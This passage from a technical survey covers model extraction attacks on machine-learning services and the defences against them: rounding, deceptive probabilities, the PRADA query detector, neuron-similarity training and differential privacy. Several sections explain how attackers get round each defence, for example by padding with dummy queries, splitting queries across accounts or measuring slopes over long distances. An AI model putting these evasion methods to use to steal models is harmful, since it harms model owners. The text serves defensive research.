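| 1 | $3 \times 3$ | 1 | Yes | 1 | None |
| 2 | $5 \times 5$ | 1 | Yes | 2 | Average, $2 \times 2$ |
| 3 | $3 \times 3$ | 2 | No | 3 | Maximum, $3 \times 3$ |

The attack used raw outputs and 700 critical points per layer, and it identified every entry in the table correctly. It also found that the pooling windows moved two positions at a time in both layers with pooling. The network classified handwritten digits with 89.3% accuracy, but its convolutional layers contained only 113 filter weights in total. Practical image classifiers often have hundreds of filters in a single layer. Finding points for all of them would be harder, and the attacker would undercount the filters if one never produced a usable point. Too few points could also make the stride look larger than it is.

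The attack removes the need to know the architecture in advance, but it still assumes a good deal about the victim model and the attacker's access:

- The network consists of convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, in a single sequence. This excludes designs such as ResNet-56, in which some connections skip layers.
- Every activation function is a ReLU.
- The attacker knows the size of the input and the number of outputs.
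- The attacker can send any real-valued input, and the network computes its answers in 64-bit arithmetic.

The method covers only the convolutional layers and relies on earlier techniques to find the width of the fully connected layers. The attacker must therefore still know the general family of the victim model.

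## Countermeasures and the assumptions they remove

A provider can make a model harder to copy by returning less information, by monitoring queries, or by changing how it trains the model. Each measure removes something that certain attacks rely on, so a defence that stops one attack may do nothing against another. Researchers have found ways around most of the defences they have tested, though this usually takes more queries.

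### Returning labels or rounded scores

The most obvious defence, according to Tramèr and colleagues, is to return only what honest customers need. A service that returns only labels and refuses incomplete queries prevents equation-solving attacks on logistic regression and Naive Bayes. Attackers can still train a copy of the model on the labels, but for linear models this takes 20 to 50 times as many queries. Most support vector machines already return only labels, so their owners have no further output to withhold.

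The evidence on whether hiding probabilities protects neural networks is mixed. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) found that seeing probabilities hardly changed how often a substitute agreed with its victim, although it helped adversarial examples transfer. Pal and colleagues found a much larger effect when copying a traffic-sign classifier. The choice of inputs may explain the difference. Juuti and colleagues' attacker started from real pictures of the kind the victim classifies, while Pal and colleagues' attacker sent unrelated photographs, for which a single label gives little information.

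Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that returning only labels, adding noise or detecting the attack would each easily break their method for exactly recovering a ReLU network's weights. Label-only attacks have since copied small trained networks, using billions of queries.

Customers who need a probability may accept a rounded one. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax regressions, keeping between two and five decimal places. Rounding to four or five places, as BigML already did, had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than adaptive retraining on labels.

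The loan model with weights $(2,-1)$ and $\beta = -1$ shows why. Rounded to two places, its probabilities at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are 0.27, 0.73 and 0.12. Solving the equations with these rounded values gives weights of about $(1.99, -1.00)$ and $\beta = -0.99$, which is close enough for nearly every applicant. Rounding destroys more information near 0 and 1. For example, 0.9991 and 0.9999 both become 1.00, although their log-odds are 7.0 and 9.2.

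Rounding probabilities could matter for Naive Bayes, which multiplies the odds once for each feature. Ten features that each triple even odds give a probability of 0.99998. To avoid such extreme probabilities, an attacker would have to choose inputs whose features roughly cancel out. No published test seems to have measured how well rounding, or any other defence, protects a Naive Bayes model.

Attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights look more fragile, because they subtract outputs that are almost equal. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, ran the 2020 attack on nine small networks. It succeeded on eight at full precision and on none when they rounded outputs to steps of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. This rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion, so the protection seemed to have no drawback.

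An adapted version of the attack measures slopes over the longest distance that crosses no crease. Suppose a network's output along a line is $7x - 19$, and the service rounds it to whole numbers. The service returns 3 at both $x = 3.1$ and $x = 3.11$, which suggests a slope of zero. At $x = 3.1$ and $x = 10$ it returns 3 and 51, which gives a slope of $48/6.9 \approx 6.96$. If the service rounds to steps of size $s$, the slope measured over a distance $D$ is wrong by at most $s/D$.

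When outputs were rounded to steps of about 0.000002 or finer, the adapted attack succeeded on all six networks with one hidden layer. With steps of about 0.00003, it succeeded on only one, because the distances it needed were longer than the gaps between creases. This coarser rounding changed the outputs by about five parts in a million, which few customers would notice.

"Success" here meant only that the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the victim's output, which is far from exact recovery. The largest victim had about 3,300 parameters. Noman and colleagues consider steps of about 0.008 safe, but their only test on a network with two hidden layers contradicts this, because the copy's error at that setting was only 11%.

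*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for one component of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Rounding to four decimals badly disrupted an attack that used small steps, but making the steps 30 times as large raised the score for recovered weight directions from 0.33 to 0.92. Larger steps also overcame most of the effect of small random noise. According to the paper, this does not prove that rounding or noise can never work.

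### Returning misleading probabilities

Some defences distort the probabilities deliberately while keeping the label. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, replace each class probability $y$ with

$$\hat y = \alpha\Big(y - \beta\big[\sigma(\gamma\,\sigma^{-1}(y)) - \tfrac12\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma^{-1}(y)$ is the log-odds of $y$, the provider chooses $\beta$ and $\gamma$ (this $\beta$ is not the model's threshold), and $\alpha$ makes the results sum to one. The formula lowers high probabilities and raises low ones, and can give the same answer for two different originals. With two classes, $\beta = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, an applicant with an 85% probability of repaying and one with 99.9% both come back as 79%. An attacker who sees 79% can't tell which is right.

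Lee and colleagues trained substitutes on the distorted probabilities, using 19,200 queries for each:

| Task | Victim's accuracy, before and after | Copy's fidelity without the defence | Copy's fidelity with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99%, 99% | 93% | 68% |
| Clothing | 87%, 87% | 95% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75%, 73% | 82% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | 43%, 43% | 48% | 2% |
| STL-10 photographs | 51%, 51% | 62% | 37% |
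| Film reviews | 81%, 81% | 84% | 60% |

Customers who use only the label lose almost nothing, but those who rely on the probability lose a great deal. For film reviews, the probability was off by 0.39 on average, enough to turn 95% into 56%. For digits, the average error was 0.17 per class, close to the maximum of 0.2 possible between two lists of ten probabilities. A lender who sets interest rates by the probability of default could not use probabilities this inaccurate.

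The attacker can also ignore the probabilities and train on the labels, which the defence leaves almost unchanged. A defence that preserves labels can therefore never do better than withholding the probabilities. On CIFAR-10, training on labels produced a copy with 78% fidelity from 19,200 queries, compared with 4,800 for an attacker with undistorted probabilities. The 19,200 queries would cost less than 10 dollars at Google's minimum price. For digits, labels alone took about 64 times as many samples to reach similar fidelity.

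Lee and colleagues tested only neural networks, and their formula suggests that linear models would be easier to attack. In the two-class example, each returned probability between 35% and 65% corresponds to only one true probability. An attacker who knew $\beta$ and $\gamma$ could choose applicants near the decision boundary, undo the distortion, and solve the usual equations.

### Detecting unusual queries

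Many attacks need inputs at carefully chosen positions, which can make their queries look different from a customer's. Juuti and colleagues built a detector, also called PRADA, that examines the distances between one account's queries:

1. For each new query, the detector finds the most similar earlier query that received the same label, and records the distance between them.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it removes extreme values and tests how closely the rest follow a bell curve.
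3. If the fit falls below a threshold, it raises an alarm.

Distances between randomly chosen points roughly follow a bell curve, and the researchers expected the same of distances between ordinary customers' queries, but distances between attackers' queries often don't follow one. In the gradient-step attack by Papernot and colleagues, the loan query $(5,1)$ leads to $(5.1, 0.9)$, and every other new query also lies about 0.14 from the one it came from, so the distances cluster around that value. A line search produces a different pattern, because each step is half as long as the last.

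The paper reports that PRADA detected all earlier extraction attacks it was tested on, without false alarms. On a digit classifier, it caught the gradient-step attack after 120 queries, only 20 of them artificial. It caught an attack by Tramèr and colleagues about 560 queries after the attacker switched from random inputs to line searches.

The detector did less well against a new attack that Juuti and colleagues designed. On traffic signs, it missed this attack completely at the threshold that avoided all false alarms. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries but would have raised many false alarms for a self-driving car that photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches.

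An attacker who knows how the detector works can add dummy queries to make the distances look normal. The researchers estimated that this would take at least three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. Hiding 1,600 queries to the digit classifier would take 14,274 dummies, but all the queries together would cost only about 8 dollars at Google's minimum price. However, suitable dummy images were hard to find, and several simple methods failed.

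PRADA is poorly suited to detecting equation-solving attacks on linear models. These attacks needed only 41 queries on average, so they would usually finish before the detector had enough distances to test. They also work with random inputs, which Juuti and colleagues counted as harmless traffic in their experiments. Lowd and Meek's label-only search should be easier to detect because it uses about 2,000 queries and consists almost entirely of line searches.

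PRADA is also weak against queries that use natural images from a different dataset. *D-ADD* found that it hardly reacted when these made up 30% of the queries to a classifier. Attacks such as Knockoff Nets use only such images, with no artificial steps between them.

Attackers can also divide their queries among accounts, as they did when they used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, and *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that most deployed defences examine one account at a time. In *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), PRADA worked against a single account but detected nothing when the attacker used many. Pooling all the accounts made the attack detectable again, but only about 1% of what the detector flagged was part of it, so a provider who blocked everything flagged would mostly block honest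 customers.

Some newer detectors evaluate each query by its content, so dividing the queries doesn't help the attacker. *FlowGuard* (2026) protects intrusion detection systems for energy networks by measuring how typical each input is of normal traffic. It was tested against attacks that generate artificial inputs, and queries that resemble normal traffic would be harder to filter out. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) found that the assumptions behind existing detectors don't carry over directly to language model queries.

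### Training neurons to be alike

Exact attacks on ReLU networks measure one neuron at a time, which is possible only if an attacker can tell the neurons apart. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, make this harder by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} \|w_i - w_j\|^2.$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the weights of two neurons in the same layer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls them together. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone can be enough, because the attack must recover that layer before it can continue to the next.

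Suppose a network contains $2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2y - 1)$ and $3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2.2y - 1)$. If both neurons switch during one measurement, the gradient jumps by $(2,-4) + (3,-6.6) = (5,-10.6)$. The attacker measures a weight ratio of $1$ to $-2.12$, which matches neither neuron. Exact duplicates would not give this protection, because two copies of the same neuron, with outgoing weights of 2 and 3, act as a single neuron with an outgoing weight of 5, which the attacker can recover.

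Kurian and Aysu tested the defence on small networks with 8 to 128 neurons per layer. Accuracy on handwritten digits changed by less than one percentage point and sometimes improved, and predictions took no longer to compute. The attack recovered unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours but had not recovered the protected ones after 48 hours. The parameter counts in their results match the first layer alone, so the recovery times probably cover only that layer. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that the defence doesn't improve theoretical security, since the attack still takes polynomial time.

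In November 2026, Wu and colleagues showed that the attack had instead failed because neurons with similar weights still switch at different places. In the example, the two creases meet at $(1,0)$, but along the line $y = 1$ they lie at $x = 3$ and $x = 3.2$, so a measurement with a step of 0.01 crosses only one of them. When the researchers checked six protected networks, none of the measurements with the smallest steps crossed two creases.

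The original program measured the signatures correctly but grouped them wrongly. It attributed two signatures to the same neuron if enough of their weight ratios agreed, even when most of the others differed. Protective training made such partial matches common, so the program merged different neurons. Wu and colleagues instead compared all the available weights and the bias, and recovered every first-layer signature in all six networks. They did not recover the signs or the later layers, so they have not shown that a protected network can be copied completely.

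This defence applies only to neural networks, because support vector machines and Naive Bayes models have no hidden neurons. It also offers little protection against substitute models, since a protected network gives nearly the same predictions as before.

### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* adds randomness to training so that including or leaving out any single record hardly changes the probability of obtaining any particular model. It is a natural defence against attacks that reveal training records, such as those on kernel machines.

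Training a model with differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from copying it, because the guarantee protects the people in the training data, not the function that training produces. Tramèr and colleagues describe a procedure that ignores its training data and always returns a logistic regression with all weights and the threshold set to zero. The procedure is perfectly private because the data have no influence on the result. The model answers 0.5 to every query, so the log-odds are always zero, and an attacker who solves the usual equations recovers every parameter.

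Tramèr and colleagues suggest applying differential privacy to the parameters instead. Two models with slightly different parameters, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, would then have to give almost indistinguishable answers. In the standard form of the definition, every possible answer must satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{answer} \mid \theta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{answer} \mid \theta'],$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The service would have to randomise its answers, and the protection would weaken with each query. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the ratio is about 1.01 after one query, 2.7 after 100, and 22,000 after 1,000. A provider would therefore have to limit queries or add more noise, and both affect honest customers. The 2016 paper left open how to make this work and how much privacy it would require.

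### What providers can do

The owner of a linear support vector machine has few options, because an attacker can copy it from labels alone with relatively few queries. Limiting each account to 1,000 queries a day would stretch a 2,050-query attack to three days, but it would also inconvenience large customers. A model with an RBF kernel can also expose training records, and returning labels instead of numerical outputs blocks the known methods of reconstructing them. However, customers lose the scores, and an attacker can still train a close copy.

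A Naive Bayes provider can refuse incomplete queries. This hides the parameters that only incomplete queries reveal, but customers with gaps in their records get no answer. An attacker can still easily copy the model's predictions from precise scores. To prevent that, the provider has to withhold the scores or make them less precise, which affects every customer who uses them.

The owner of an image classifier can return only labels and accept only ordinary image files. Customers can still send the same pictures but no longer receive probabilities. The file format rules out the tiny input changes that exact attacks need. Monitoring each account with PRADA uses up to about 30 megabytes of memory for every 6,000 queries and may raise false alarms. None of these measures reliably stops an attacker who sends ordinary photographs and trains a substitute on the labels.
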